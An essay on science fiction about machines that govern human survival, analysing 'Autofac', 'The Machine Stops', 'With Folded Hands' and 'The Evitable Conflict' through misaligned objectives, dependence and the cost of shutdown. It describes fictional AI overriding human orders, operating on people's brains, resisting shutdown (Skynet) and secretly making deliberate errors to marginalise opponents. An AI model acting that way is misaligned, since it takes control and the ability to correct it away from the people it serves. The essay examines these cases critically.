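# Science fiction about automated systems that govern human survival

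## What these stories are about, and how they can be studied

Science fiction about automated systems that govern human survival includes stories, novels, films, television series and games in which a whole population's survival depends on a machine. The machine may grow food, pump air, keep people from hurting themselves, ration scarce goods or control missiles. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is the best-known early example, and writers have returned to the idea ever since. Literary critics read these works for what they suggest about power and technology. Social scientists count them and try to measure their effect on audiences. People who argue about real machines also cite them, and sometimes treat a plot as evidence, which causes much of the confusion.

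### Governing systems and rogue robots

In this report, a *governing system* is an automated system in a story that determines whether a whole population survives. People either cannot live without it or cannot escape it. The population can be smaller than all of humanity, such as the residents of a sealed city, but nobody in it can simply leave.

That condition separates the governing system from the more familiar single rogue robot. When the android Ava turns on her maker in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), she endangers the people in one house. *The Terminator* (1984) has both kinds of machine. The android of the title hunts one woman, and destroying it saves her. Skynet, the defence network that sent it, has already started a nuclear war and can reach everyone still alive. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a harder case because it controls the crew's life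 support. But the crew is only a handful of people and the rest of humanity is unaffected, so HAL falls just outside the definition.

Robots with faces get most of the attention, partly because film and television need bodies and human actors can play robots, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. This is a 2018 account of four workshops that the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It treats stories of bodiless machines as a sub-genre that includes Forster's Machine and the Minds that run society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Most governing systems also belong in this sub-genre, but a governing system can have bodies. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), one central machine directs an enormous number of robots.

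Governing systems do four jobs in fiction:

- They supply, as the automatic factories do in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955).
- They protect, as Williamson's robots do by letting nobody run a risk.
- They ration, as the central computer does in Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), where people need its permission for goods, journeys and children.
- They threaten, as the missile-commanding computer does in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966).

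The jobs overlap, because a system that supplies what people need can also withhold it. In Forster's story, people who will not revere the Machine face "Homelessness", which means expulsion to the surface, where almost nobody can still live. Each label names the main way a system controls people, and a reader could reasonably sort some works differently.

### Objectives, agency and dependence

Stephen Cave, a Cambridge philosopher who studies stories about intelligent machines, observes in Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind* that every technical advance brings "both power and dependence". His example is Google Maps, which lets people always find their way but has made them forget how their ancestors did it, by looking at which side of a tree the moss grew on.

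Suppose all the drivers in a town follow a navigation app. The app's *objective* is the goal its builders gave it, such as the shortest driving time. It is a *misaligned objective* if the app works as designed but produces results that the builders or the townspeople do not want, such as sending every driver past a primary school to save each of them four minutes. A courier experiences *loss of agency* if her employer fines her for leaving the app's route, because she can no longer choose a better road even if she knows one. *Dependence* sets in when nobody in town, including ambulance crews, remembers the streets or owns a paper map.

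These conditions can occur separately. The courier has lost agency without being dependent, since she could still drive if the app stopped working. The ambulance crew may be free to ignore the app but unable to do without it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automation* entry draws a similar distinction among the fears that displaced the old dream of a utopia run by machines. One is that people will become "enslaved", or turn into automata themselves, through reliance on machines. Another is that total dependence would leave them helpless if the machines broke down. Forster's plot depends on such a breakdown, whereas Williamson's robots cause trouble because they work perfectly.

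The same service can look like a hope or a fear, often depending on who has control. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope for a life free of work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant, though the machine may do the same work in both cases.

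Dependence matters most when somebody wants to stop the system. If the town turns its app off tonight, the street by the school goes quiet, but tomorrow an ambulance arrives late. If the system does harm *h* each year and would otherwise run for *T* more years, and stopping it would cause harm *C*, then switching it off is worth it only if *hT* is greater than *C*. *C* grows each year as old skills fade and old equipment rusts, so stopping does the least harm at the start, when the system's own harm is hardest to see and nobody has much reason to stop. A gradual shutdown can reduce *C*, provided that someone still knows how to build the replacement. People have until the stores run out to replace a system that supplies food, but they may have only minutes if it supplies air.

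*Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) recounts how the computing pioneer Alan Turing made light of hostile thinking machines by imagining that people might defend themselves by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that even then the species ought to feel humbled. This defence suits a machine that plays chess but not one that runs the water pumps, because turning it off could also cut off the water.

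### From *Erewhon* to the present

The argument about switching machines off is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller visits a country that destroyed most of its machines after a scholar there argued that they were evolving much faster than people and would end up as their masters. The scholar admits that people can't destroy every machine, because he thinks that without any tools, or the knowledge to make more, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. He therefore recommends destroying only what people can spare. No automated system governs Erewhon, since its people act before one exists, but the scholar's argument already addresses human dependence on machines. Butler later recalled that the first part of the book he wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", an article that appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863.

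Forster's "The Machine Stops" was first published in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. The Royal Society dates it to 1928, when Forster included it in a book, and the nineteen-year difference matters when connecting the story with historical events. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Forster was responding to the optimistic futures of H. G. Wells. Optimistic stories continued to appear, including Hugo Gernsback's *Ralph 124C 41+*, serialised from 1911, which gives much attention to machines that provide the necessities of life.

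Between 1945 and 1970, such stories could draw on real computers and nuclear weapons. Oxford University Press quotes newspaper warnings from the late 1940s and early 1950s that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". It also quotes predictions that thinking machines would make many workers redundant, and a description of a pilot version of Turing's ACE computer as "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Fiction of the period was more varied. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry calls revolts against a more or less benign ruling machine "commonplace", but also notes that Isaac Asimov consistently favoured a machine-run society, from "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) onwards.

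The works below are well-known examples, mostly in English. They show when each kind of system appears, but not how common it was.

| Year | Work | Form | Main job of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | "The Machine Stops" | Story | Supply |
| 1935 | "The Machine" (John W. Campbell) | Story | Supply |
| 1947 | "With Folded Hands" | Story | Protect |
| 1950 | "The Evitable Conflict" | Story | Ration (plans the world economy) |
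| 1955 | "Autofac" | Story | Supply |
| 1966 | *Colossus* | Novel | Threaten |
| 1967 | "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (Harlan Ellison) | Story | Threaten |
| 1970 | *This Perfect Day* | Novel | Ration |
| 1970 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | Film | Threaten |
| 1983 | *WarGames* | Film | Threaten |
| 1984 | *The Terminator* | Film | Threaten |
| 1999 | *The Matrix* | Film | Supply (to captives) |
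| 2008 | *WALL-E* | Film | Supply (aboard a starship) |
| 2012 | *Psycho-Pass* | Television | Protect (polices a nation) |
| 2017 | *Horizon Zero Dawn* | Game | Supply (restores a dead biosphere) |
| 2020 | *Westworld*, third season | Television | Ration (steers careers and marriages) |
| 2025 | *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* | Film | Threaten |

### Three claims that need different evidence

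People who cite these stories in arguments tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the stories describe a real danger, that they change what people believe, and that they change what people or institutions do. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a film can frighten millions of people about something that could never happen, and few people may read a story that warns of a real danger.

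A plot cannot show that a dangerous outcome is likely, because the author chose the outcome. That choice is not neutral, since the Royal Society points out that storytelling favours conflict and that a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. Fictional catastrophes, however numerous, are therefore very poor evidence about machines, although they are good evidence about what holds an audience.

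A story can set out a mechanism clearly enough for someone to check it. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Skynet this way. Many people who work on AI risk dislike the comparison because audiences see Skynet as malicious, while the worry is about a system that is merely amoral. Others reply that Skynet fights back when people try to disable it, and that avoiding shutdown would serve many goals, malicious or not. The explainer recommends treating such comparisons as illustrations rather than arguments, which seems right. Close reading can establish what the mechanism in a story is, but finding out whether anything outside the story works that way requires accident records, tests of actual systems and engineering studies of how, say, a power grid fails.

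The claim about belief needs evidence about people. Content analysis, in which researchers code many works by fixed categories and count the results, shows only what audiences could have seen. A survey can show that people who watch more of these films are more afraid of machines, but this may be because fearful people choose such films. A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different materials, though it may capture only an opinion that fades within days.

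Evidence of what films contain is easily mistaken for evidence of how they affect the public. At the first of the Royal Society's workshops, a speaker presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, recurred in films about AI. Control also came up in the Society's discussions with members of the public about machine learning, and the Society noted the match in its write-up. The match may well be real, but it doesn't show whether films taught the public to worry or film-makers shared a worry the public already had. Films were also never the only source of such worries, as the newspapers of the 1940s show.

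One possible explanation of how fiction could shape belief is that fictional narratives mix with factual knowledge and crowd it out. *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post by the editor of an international-relations journal, describes work by J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave on this process. Their account is about stories in general, and only studies of audiences can establish how strongly it applies to stories about automated systems that govern.

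To show that fiction changed what somebody did, you need a record of the decision (drafts, minutes, testimony, dates) and some reason to think it would otherwise have gone differently. Confident claims are much easier to find than this kind of evidence. The Royal Society asserts that narratives "influence human action, thought and social outcomes", and warns that misleading ones could produce bad regulation and misdirected research money. These conclusions came from discussions among more than 150 experts. The Society says its write-up is not a systematic review, and lists a better evidence base among the things still to be developed. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) quotes the reasonable but so far untested hope that more diverse stories could "feed back into the research" and into the data behind real systems.

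Officials' own words provide better material. Reynolds (2023) reports that General John Shanahan, testifying to the US Congress on military uses of AI, wanted people to believe that the technology was "real and not just science fiction", and that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, used the *Terminator* films as a focal point for thinking about military competition between great powers. Fiction gave these men a shared point of reference, but their choice of comparison does not show whether either would have recommended anything different had the films never been made.

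## Machines that supply everything people need

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) is about factories that nobody can stop. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a system that supplies almost the whole human race breaks down and nobody can mend it. Neither system is malicious, and both work well for years. The failures depend on details that short summaries tend to omit, such as the exact rule for closing a factory or what happens to a complaint about the music.

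### The rule for closing the factories

*Galaxy Science Fiction*, an American magazine, published "Autofac" in November 1955. The story, which Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* reproduces, takes place after a nuclear war. Early in that war, about five years before the story opens, a network of automatic factories took over production across the planet. Driverless trucks still bring the survivors food, clothing, medical supplies and radios. The survivors want to run industry themselves, but nobody left knows how to signal to the factories that the fighting is over. The war wiped out the knowledge of the Institute of Applied Cybernetics, which had controlled the network.

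Dick never states the network's objective in "Autofac" in one sentence, but what the machines say and do implies it. Each factory must supply the people in its area with the goods that its instruction tapes list as necessary, until somebody else supplies them. Many readers probably forget this stop condition, which a machine from the factory explains to the settlers. The "inoperative cycle" will begin when the network's production "merely duplicates outside production". The factory keeps taking samples, finds no outside production, and carries on.

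The network shuts down when the people in an area make as much for themselves as the network makes for them. To produce anything, they need equipment and raw materials. But the network controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk, the machine says there are no cows, and search teams from every factory scour the country for the last scraps of metal. People therefore produce nothing, and because they produce nothing, the network keeps the equipment and the metal. Perine, one of the settlers, sees the trap at once and shouts that they will never get a chance to show what they can do.

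The rule makes sense as an emergency measure, because it keeps the only food factory in Kansas from closing just because some hungry people say they can manage without it. The mistake was to give *O* no way to grow. The Institute could have fixed an end date or set aside some of the ore for human workshops. It seems to have relied on its own power to give the order, and that power disappeared with the people who knew how to use it. It also set no limit on the network's total consumption. Each factory has its own territory, but the network can go on mining forever, and O'Neill, the settler who knows most about it, says that the Institute ranked the network's claim on resources above that of "mere people". The network has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

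The roboticist Murphy (2018), in *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, describes the factories as mindless automation, so stupid that they keep producing after the war has removed most of the demand. The story supports this less than one might expect. Most of each delivery is food, and the settlers send the factories orders for other things they want. They resent the network because it is using up the minerals they would need to rebuild and won't let them take over. They are objecting to a monopoly, which can be intolerable even when it supplies the right amount of goods.

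### What the settlers try

O'Neill thinks the problem is entirely one of communication. He, Perine and another man, Morrison, wait for a truck and smash everything it delivers. The truck radios the factory and drops an identical load. The men then heave the cartons back onto the truck, which tips them off again. Neither protest works because the delivery system treats a smashed or returned carton as one that still needs delivering.

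Next they drink some of the milk and spit it out with a great show of disgust. The truck ejects a form with a box for each possible defect, from sour to incorrectly labelled. O'Neill refuses to tick any of them, because the factory would test for that defect, find nothing wrong and ignore them. In the blank space at the bottom, they write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", using a word O'Neill has made up. The factory has no entry for the word, so it sends a representative, a talking machine that collects data. In a dead technician's cheerful voice, the machine warns its hearers that it is incapable of conceptual thought.

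So the settlers reach the factory only by making a complaint that its designers did not foresee, and the conversation still goes badly. O'Neill defines "pizzled" as the condition of a product made when nobody needs it. The representative replies that its analysis shows a need for milk in the area, and that the original tapes class milk as essential to the human diet. When O'Neill says they would rather go without, it tells him that this is contrary to the tapes. The network judges need by nutritional facts recorded before the war, and takes account of what people want now only when they order more goods.

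Morrison hits the machine representative with a steel pipe, and the others in the room join in. A repair team rolls in, gathers up the pieces and leaves, and a duplicate representative walks in. O'Neill has kept out of the fight because he expects violence will only lead the network to build more defences. After he once shorted out a factory's fence near Chicago and stole some of its data tapes, the factory put up a better fence.

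The duplicate then tells O'Neill that destroying equipment is against human interests because raw materials are running dangerously low, and this gives him his last idea. Vehicles from different factories normally ignore each other, but he wonders what would happen if two neighbouring factories were both badly short of the same material. The settlers work out from back-order sheets that Detroit and Pittsburgh are short of tungsten. They strip it from cutting tools, surgical instruments and magnets in every settlement, and pile it up at a point the same distance from both factories. Pittsburgh's machines find the heap first. Detroit's machines ram them, and that night both sides bring up weapons and start gathering allies.

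The plan works, but with ruinous results. The settlers receive word that the factory has suspended all shipments until further notice, and over the next thirteen months the factories bomb one another to pieces. The settlers now live on ragged wheat, hammer out their own tools, and get around in horse-drawn carts and a few trucks converted to burn wood. They have kept trade going and nobody seems to be starving, but O'Neill looks at the shabby settlement and asks whether this is what they set out to get.

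The representative has justified everything the network does by the needs of consumers, yet once two factories compete for ore, shipments to consumers stop for over a year. A means of supplying people has come before supplying them, much as O'Neill said it would when he described the Institute's priorities. By the end the settlers are feeding and clothing themselves, so *O* is finally above zero. They are closer than ever to meeting the condition for a handover, but they got there by wrecking everything the network could have handed over. None of the characters mentions this irony.

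### Seeds

In the last attack, a flying bomb from San Francisco follows a damaged ore cart into the Kansas City factory and blows it up from inside. O'Neill and Morrison climb down to look for salvage and feel the floor humming at the bottom. They cut through it with a blowtorch and briefly see a brightly lit production line. The machines stop, one machine welds a plate over the hole, and the humming starts again.

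On the surface they find a nozzle hidden among vines. Every few moments it fires a metal pellet into the sky at a slightly different angle. One pellet has cracked open against a rock face, and microscopic machines are crawling out of it and building. A second pellet, further along, has produced a recognisable miniature of the factory they have just seen destroyed. O'Neill wonders whether some of the pellets are fast enough to leave the Earth. The Tech's *The customer's always right* (2018) retells this as rockets leaving every factory to colonise the stars, but the story describes only one nozzle, and O'Neill is only guessing that pellets might reach space.

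The settlers can't rely on destruction to win, because the factories replicate. If the nozzle fires once every ten seconds, it releases 8,640 pellets a day. Even if the settlers find and crush 999 out of every 1,000, eight or nine survive from each day's firing, and each one that grows to full size can build its own nozzle. The number of factories falls only if each leaves, on average, fewer than one successor. If each leaves more than one, the number grows until the factories use up the raw materials that the settlers went to war to save.

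"Autofac" is an early story about self-replicating machines, though not Philip K. Dick's first. In his "Second Variety" (1953), automatic factories build robots that hunt soldiers. Thomas Disch, who reprinted "Autofac" in his anthology *The Ruins of Earth* (1971), considered it one of science fiction's earliest ecological warnings. Dick, however, explained in 1976 that his idea was that factories running entirely without people could come to show "the instinct for survival" found in living things, and might hit on the same ways of staying alive.

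The seeds and the many comparisons of the factory's vehicles to insects and wild animals fit that account very well. But it is hard to tell an instinct for survival from good wartime engineering. Anyone designing a factory to withstand nuclear attack would include repair crews, sealed compartments and some way of starting again. O'Neill describes the buried line as "set to continue after the rest is gone", which sounds like something the designers arranged. The factory could also protect itself without an instinct, because it has to survive to follow its order to keep delivering milk. Dick's remark, made two decades after publication, is good evidence of what he meant to suggest, but the text leaves open whether the factories develop anything that their builders did not put there.

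The published text of "Autofac" may not be entirely Dick's, so it would be unwise to rest much on any single phrase. Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, habitually altered stories he had accepted, and his meddling with "Autofac" annoyed Dick so much that he refused to sell Gold anything more unless Gold stopped. *Galaxy* had been Dick's main source of income, and no story of his appeared there again until 1959.

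It is also uncertain what the new factories will do once they reach full size. They might sample the area, find wheat and home-made cloth, and produce less, or they might just as easily start digging for tungsten. O'Neill says that they are back where they started, and that he doesn't know whether this is for better or worse.

### When there are not enough customers

Travis Beacham changed the story a good deal when he adapted it for the television anthology series *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*. According to Den of Geek's *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams episode 8 review*, he set it twenty years after the war. The rejected product is now a pair of trainers, though the word "pizzled" still works. The factory's representative becomes Alice, an android who looks like a beautiful woman. This Autofac pollutes the land and produces unwanted clothes, electronics and Christmas decorations,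 so the adaptation does contain the surplus that people tend to read into Dick's story.

The larger change comes late, when the settlers, who believe they are the last human beings, turn out to be replicas. The Autofac needed consumers for its output, so it manufactured some and filtered their perception to keep them from finding out. In Dick's version, the network serves a need that would exist without it. In Beacham's, the factory's job should be over once its customers are gone, but it treats their absence as another shortage to fill. This objective is more badly misaligned than the original, because a system that can create the demand it serves never has to run out of reasons to continue.

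The episode ends more happily than the story. Its heroine, Emily, is a replica of the Autofac's inventor, and she disables the machine by infecting it with code. Beacham gives her the knowledge to do this, which Dick's characters lack because their experts vanished in the war. Murphy much prefers the story to the episode.

Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" appeared in *Galaxy* in April 1954, six months before Dick's agent received the manuscript of "Autofac". In the story, robots make an abundance of everything, and because waste is forbidden, everyone has a quota of goods to use up. Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018) explains that the rich may live quietly in a one-room house, perhaps without a car, while the poor have to get through mansions, luxury cars and more food than they have time to eat. Morey, the hero, works one day a week because consuming takes up the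 other six, and his wife, who grew up in a family with very little to consume, finds poverty exhausting.

Robots eventually do some of the consuming too. Ansible's *Frederik Pohl* explains that the Ration Board insists on "satisfaction circuits" for them, because goods that a robot wore out without enjoying would count as waste. The joke uses the same reasoning as Beacham's episode, that somebody must supply the demand because production is fixed.

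Gold came up with the premise of Pohl's story. According to the e-book catalogue OverDrive, he offered it to almost all his regular writers, and everyone, including Pohl, told him it lacked all credibility. Their objection was reasonable, because Pohl's society could presumably just make less. Dick's settlers want to do that but can't reach the controls, whereas Pohl's society has a functioning government that controls the machines and chooses not to intervene, so the compulsion comes from people. The critic M. J. Ryder, quoted in Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016), draws a similar lesson from the fiction of Pohl, a former advertising copywriter, which is that people can behave like machines without needing any machines.

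### A supply system that nobody can mend

In "The Machine Stops", production fails. Forster (1928) reprinted the story in *The eternal moment, and other stories*, where its second part is titled "The Mending Apparatus", and the plot depends on repair. People live underground, each alone in an identical hexagonal room. Buttons summon food, clothes, music, a hot bath, a bed, or the faces of friends on a glowing plate. Vashti gives lectures from her armchair, while her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, has begun to find this life unbearable. The Book of the Machine, issued by a Central Committee, lists the button to press for any difficulty. In a 1947 preface quoted by OverDrive, Forster described the Wells future he was answering as one of the "earlier heavens", and for a long time the Machine does work as a sort of heaven.

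In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the authorities fit the population to a fixed number of rooms. They examine every infant at birth and destroy those who promise to be too strong, on the theory that athletic people would be unhappy in a sedentary life. The Committee refuses Kuno's request to become a father because his is not a type that the Machine should hand on, while another man has to travel to Sumatra "for the purpose of propagating the race". Parents' duties end at birth, and public nurseries raise the children, who later move into the rooms of people who have died. People also need permission to die. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after an unsuccessful lecture, but deaths may not exceed births, and the Machine has so far refused her.

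The Mending Apparatus is in perfect order when it first appears. Kuno finds a forgotten ventilation shaft and climbs to the surface without the legally required permit. His weight on the handle releases the metal stopper at the top, air pressure blows it out, and he lies in the grass breathing the air that escapes. By evening the Apparatus has sealed the gap below. Long white worms then come up the shaft and clear the hollow of everything that will move, dragging Kuno down with the brushwood and ferns as if he were part of the leak. He believes he saw them kill a woman who had come to help him.

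Some years later Vashti notices gasping sounds in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to deal with them shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it doesn't take personal complaints directly and that the Mending Apparatus committee will forward hers in its turn. When she asks that committee whether anyone else has complained, it calls the question "unmechanical" and won't answer. So nobody can find out whether a fault is local or worldwide. A friend who hears a jarring noise can't tell whether it is in the wall or in her own head.

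The decline is slow because people adjust to it. They complain about mouldy fruit, stinking bathwater and bad rhymes from the poetry machine, and after a while they stop noticing. Then beds all over the world fail to appear, and nobody can adjust to going without sleep. The narrator dates the collapse of humanity from that night. The Committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The public is touched, and a famous lecturer proposes that everyone wait patiently for its recovery because it has treated them so well in the past.

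Waiting is the wrong policy because unrepaired faults can weaken the repair system itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the Machine develops 100 faults a day and the Apparatus can repair 120. Everything gets fixed promptly, as Vashti remembers it always did. If wear then reduces the Apparatus to 95 repairs a day, five faults go unmended each day, or 1,825 in a year. In a machine the size of the world, these might cause only minor problems, such as bad music. But a few of the faults will be in the Apparatus. They reduce its capacity further, so the list of faults grows faster and more of the new ones occur in the Apparatus. Only a repairer outside this loop could stop the decline, and the Machine has none, so its users experience years of minor irritation followed by sudden ruin.

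The Machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" cannot be repaired because there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". The "master brains" who built it left full directions, which survive, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, so nobody can see how a fault in one part would bring down another. During the crisis the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Soon afterwards the communication system fails everywhere at once, followed by the light and the air.

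Kuno tells his mother that the Machine develops and proceeds, "but not to our goal", and that it would let people die if it could work without them. The events don't really support this, because wear could explain them without any purpose on the Machine's part, and the narrator blames the human desire for comfort. Even the Central Committee only announces changes that everyone was already drifting towards. The air-ships, for example, still cross the world on time and arrive empty, though hardly anybody travels any more, because it was easier to keep the service running than to stop or reduce it.

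### Who can complain, repair or leave

The autofac handles complaints far better than the Machine does. It sends the settler an investigator who listens, tests the product and explains the network's reasoning. When Vashti complains, she is only promised that her complaint will be dealt with in its turn. Even before the decline, she sees no point in objecting that her bed is too large, because beds are the same size everywhere and a second size would mean "vast alterations in the Machine". But O'Neill is no better off than she is, because neither complaint reaches anyone who could act on it. O'Neill needs someone with the authority to change a rule, and there has been no such person since the Institute disappeared. The Committee that answers Vashti has no engineer who understands the problem.

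The two stories differ most over repair. The autofacs mend themselves so well that sabotage is useless, while the Machine loses that ability, and then nothing can save it. In both, though, people don't understand the system well enough to repair it themselves. O'Neill counts as an expert largely because he once broke into a factory, and when he gets inside another, he can't lift the wreckage because he has no hoist. Anyone who understood either system well enough to repair it could also turn it off. So a population that gives up repairing its governing system because the system repairs itself also gives up its best chance of stopping it safely.

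In "Autofac", people can leave the factory network, but life without tools is hard. From a helicopter, O'Neill sees people who have stayed in the ruins of their own town, beyond the reach of any factory. They have a few acres of wilting vegetables, some chickens and a sick horse. He pities them, but Morrison says it is their own fault for not moving to a settlement.

In the Machine's world, people can at first visit the surface with a permit and a respirator. The authorities later abolish respirators, and the public, which had come to think such trips vulgar, accepts this quietly. After that, the only way to the surface is Homelessness, the punishment of expulsion that the Committee threatened Kuno with after his climb. The bones of people expelled after a Great Rebellion still lie around the exits as a lesson. Kuno insists that some of the exiles survive, and as the city dies he tells Vashti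 that he has met them and loved them. His word is the only evidence, and she once thought him mad. If he is right, humanity survives only because some people received the Machine's worst punishment.

The settlers outlive their supplier and the city-dwellers don't, largely because Dick's settlers have depended on the factories for only about five years. They still remember how to grow wheat and shoe a horse, and they can breathe outdoors. Vashti's people have been dependent for generations. They have forgotten how to provide for themselves, and their bodies are as soft as those of the starship passengers in *WALL-E*. One man drops his Book on the way to an air-ship, where no mechanical floor will lift it for him. He feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him, then walks on without it.

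As the city collapses in "The Machine Stops", Vashti predicts that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow, and Kuno answers that humanity has learnt its lesson. In "Autofac", O'Neill and Morrison may have learnt their lesson too, but new factories are already growing from the pellets without anyone having to start them.

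## Machines that protect people from harm

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (July 1947) and Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950), both published in the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, give machines nearly the same objective. In Williamson's story, the results are so bad that the hero ends up pretending to be happy to keep the machines from operating on his brain, while Asimov's closes with a scientist suggesting that rule by machines may be wonderful.

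Williamson's robots, the humanoids, follow a Prime Directive, which they advertise on a shop sign as "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947). Asimov's robots follow three laws. The First forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey orders unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on the two writers, finds that both sets of rules make the same basic points, although Williamson's doesn't mention self-preservation. The Prime Directive lists obedience before protection, but in practice the humanoids put protection first, as Asimov's robots do, and disregard orders that would leave somebody at risk.

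### From guarding to surgery

Underhill sells androids, which are clumsy household robots, in a small town called Two Rivers. He finds a new shop selling humanoids, small black machines that employ no human salesmen. The next morning one of them is waiting in his office with a form that would sign over his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. "Human enterprise is no longer necessary", it says. Underhill says he would rather run his business and support his family, and it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive. The humanoids can close him down without force. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work, and the bank, impressed by the Institute's enormous deposit, refuses Underhill another loan.

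Underhill, driving home in a rage, goes through a stop light into cross traffic. The humanoid that pulls him over says that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It has a point, since Underhill could have killed someone, but the same reasoning applies to kitchen knives, stairs and cigarettes.

Most safety rules allow some danger because somebody has to do the work. Once machines can do all the driving and cooking, that danger is unnecessary, and a rule to guard people from harm gives no reason to allow it. Suppose a careful man has a one in 10,000 chance each year of hurting himself in his workshop, and no chance if a humanoid does the job instead. The difference is tiny, but the directive doesn't tell the humanoids to weigh it against anything else, such as his right to take the risk. The same rule therefore becomes stricter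 as the machines become more capable.

Underhill likes working with his hands. On the evening after he first sees the humanoids, he whistles as he mends a sagging screen door. Before long he has no tools, and the doors of his house open only for humanoids. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the outcome as a ban on anything "dangerous, exciting, or new". That description doesn't quite fit what happens to his daughter Gay, whose music lessons the family could barely afford. Nobody forbids her to play the violin, but she gives it up because she will never play as well as the humanoids do.

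The directive doesn't mention unhappiness, but the humanoids count it as harm from the start. The first one Underhill meets boasts that they have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. If a man misses his tools, the humanoids can give them back, which makes him happier but leaves him at risk, or they can operate on his brain so that he stops missing them. The operation removes both the unhappiness and the risk, so by their reading of the directive it is the better choice. According to Troynovant, the operation can also remove the memory of having rebelled.

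### Why the inventor cannot stop them

Sledge, the old man who lodges above Underhill's garage, invented the humanoids to end war. He was afraid that people would use such powerful machines for selfish purposes, so he designed them so that nobody could change the directive or tamper with the central brain on his home planet, Wing IV. This was a sensible precaution against a future dictator, but it also stopped Sledge from changing the humanoids once he saw what he had made. He has spent nearly fifty years moving from planet to planet to stay ahead of them.

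In the garage apartment, Sledge is building a device to destroy the central brain from 109 light-years away. The plan makes sense because the brain controls all the humanoids, which number in the billions according to Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoids by Jack Williamson*. If it worked, though, planets where nobody has driven a car or cooked a meal for decades would lose the machines they depend on. Williamson pays little attention to this dependence, which might have made Sledge's success nearly as terrible as his failure.

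The device fails, and the humanoids operate on Sledge. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they tell him that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. He wakes cheerful and grateful. On the way home, Underhill assures the humanoid beside him that he is very happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

### Four Machines and their mistakes

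"The Evitable Conflict" takes place in 2052. Four Machines, enormous robot brains without bodies, plan the economies of the world's four Regions (the East, the Tropics, Europe and the North), which have 3.3 billion people in total. People keep their jobs, and managers follow the Machines' advice on what to produce and where because the advice is good. War, famine and unemployment have ended.

Then small things begin to go wrong. An official in the East tells Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, that waste there is still below a tenth of one per cent of turnover, but Byerley remembers when it was nearer a thousandth of one per cent. The hundredfold rise does little damage, but Byerley worries because the Machines shouldn't make mistakes at all, and he fears that people who lose faith in them will go back to fighting. Deseret News (2026) introduces the plot by saying that the Machines "are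 starting to glitch", which is also Byerley's first thought.

Byerley rules out one explanation after another for the Machines' errors. Nobody can inspect the Machines for faults, because people designed each one in ten rounds, using one artificial brain to design a more complicated one each time. The head of research nevertheless insists that errors in their circuits are impossible. False data are also unlikely, since a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with everything else it knows, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain its own error over steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." He decides that people must be ignoring the Machines' instructions and finds that members of an anti-Machine group, the Society for Humanity, are involved in several of the failures.

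| What went wrong | Members of the Society involved | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| An iodine plant in the East fails after a more efficient rival opens in the same city | Rama Vrasayana, who ran it | His position (he becomes an engineer at the rival plant) |
| A cave-in delays the Mexican Canal by two months | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge | His post |
| The mercury mines at Almaden in Spain produce too little | At least one man at the company that controls them | The mines, which the company is selling |
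| World Steel makes 20,000 long tons too much | Five of its directors | Control of the industry, or so Calvin predicts |

In Asimov's story, Byerley wants to outlaw the Society and make applicants for every executive and technical post swear that they don't belong to it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him he has it backwards. She first argues that nobody can really disobey a Machine, because it notices who ignores its advice and allows for this the next time. If it needs 1,000 tons of steel from a manager who always makes a tenth more than it asks for, it can ask for 909. Disobedience therefore can't explain the errors, and Calvin concludes that the Machines are making them on purpose.

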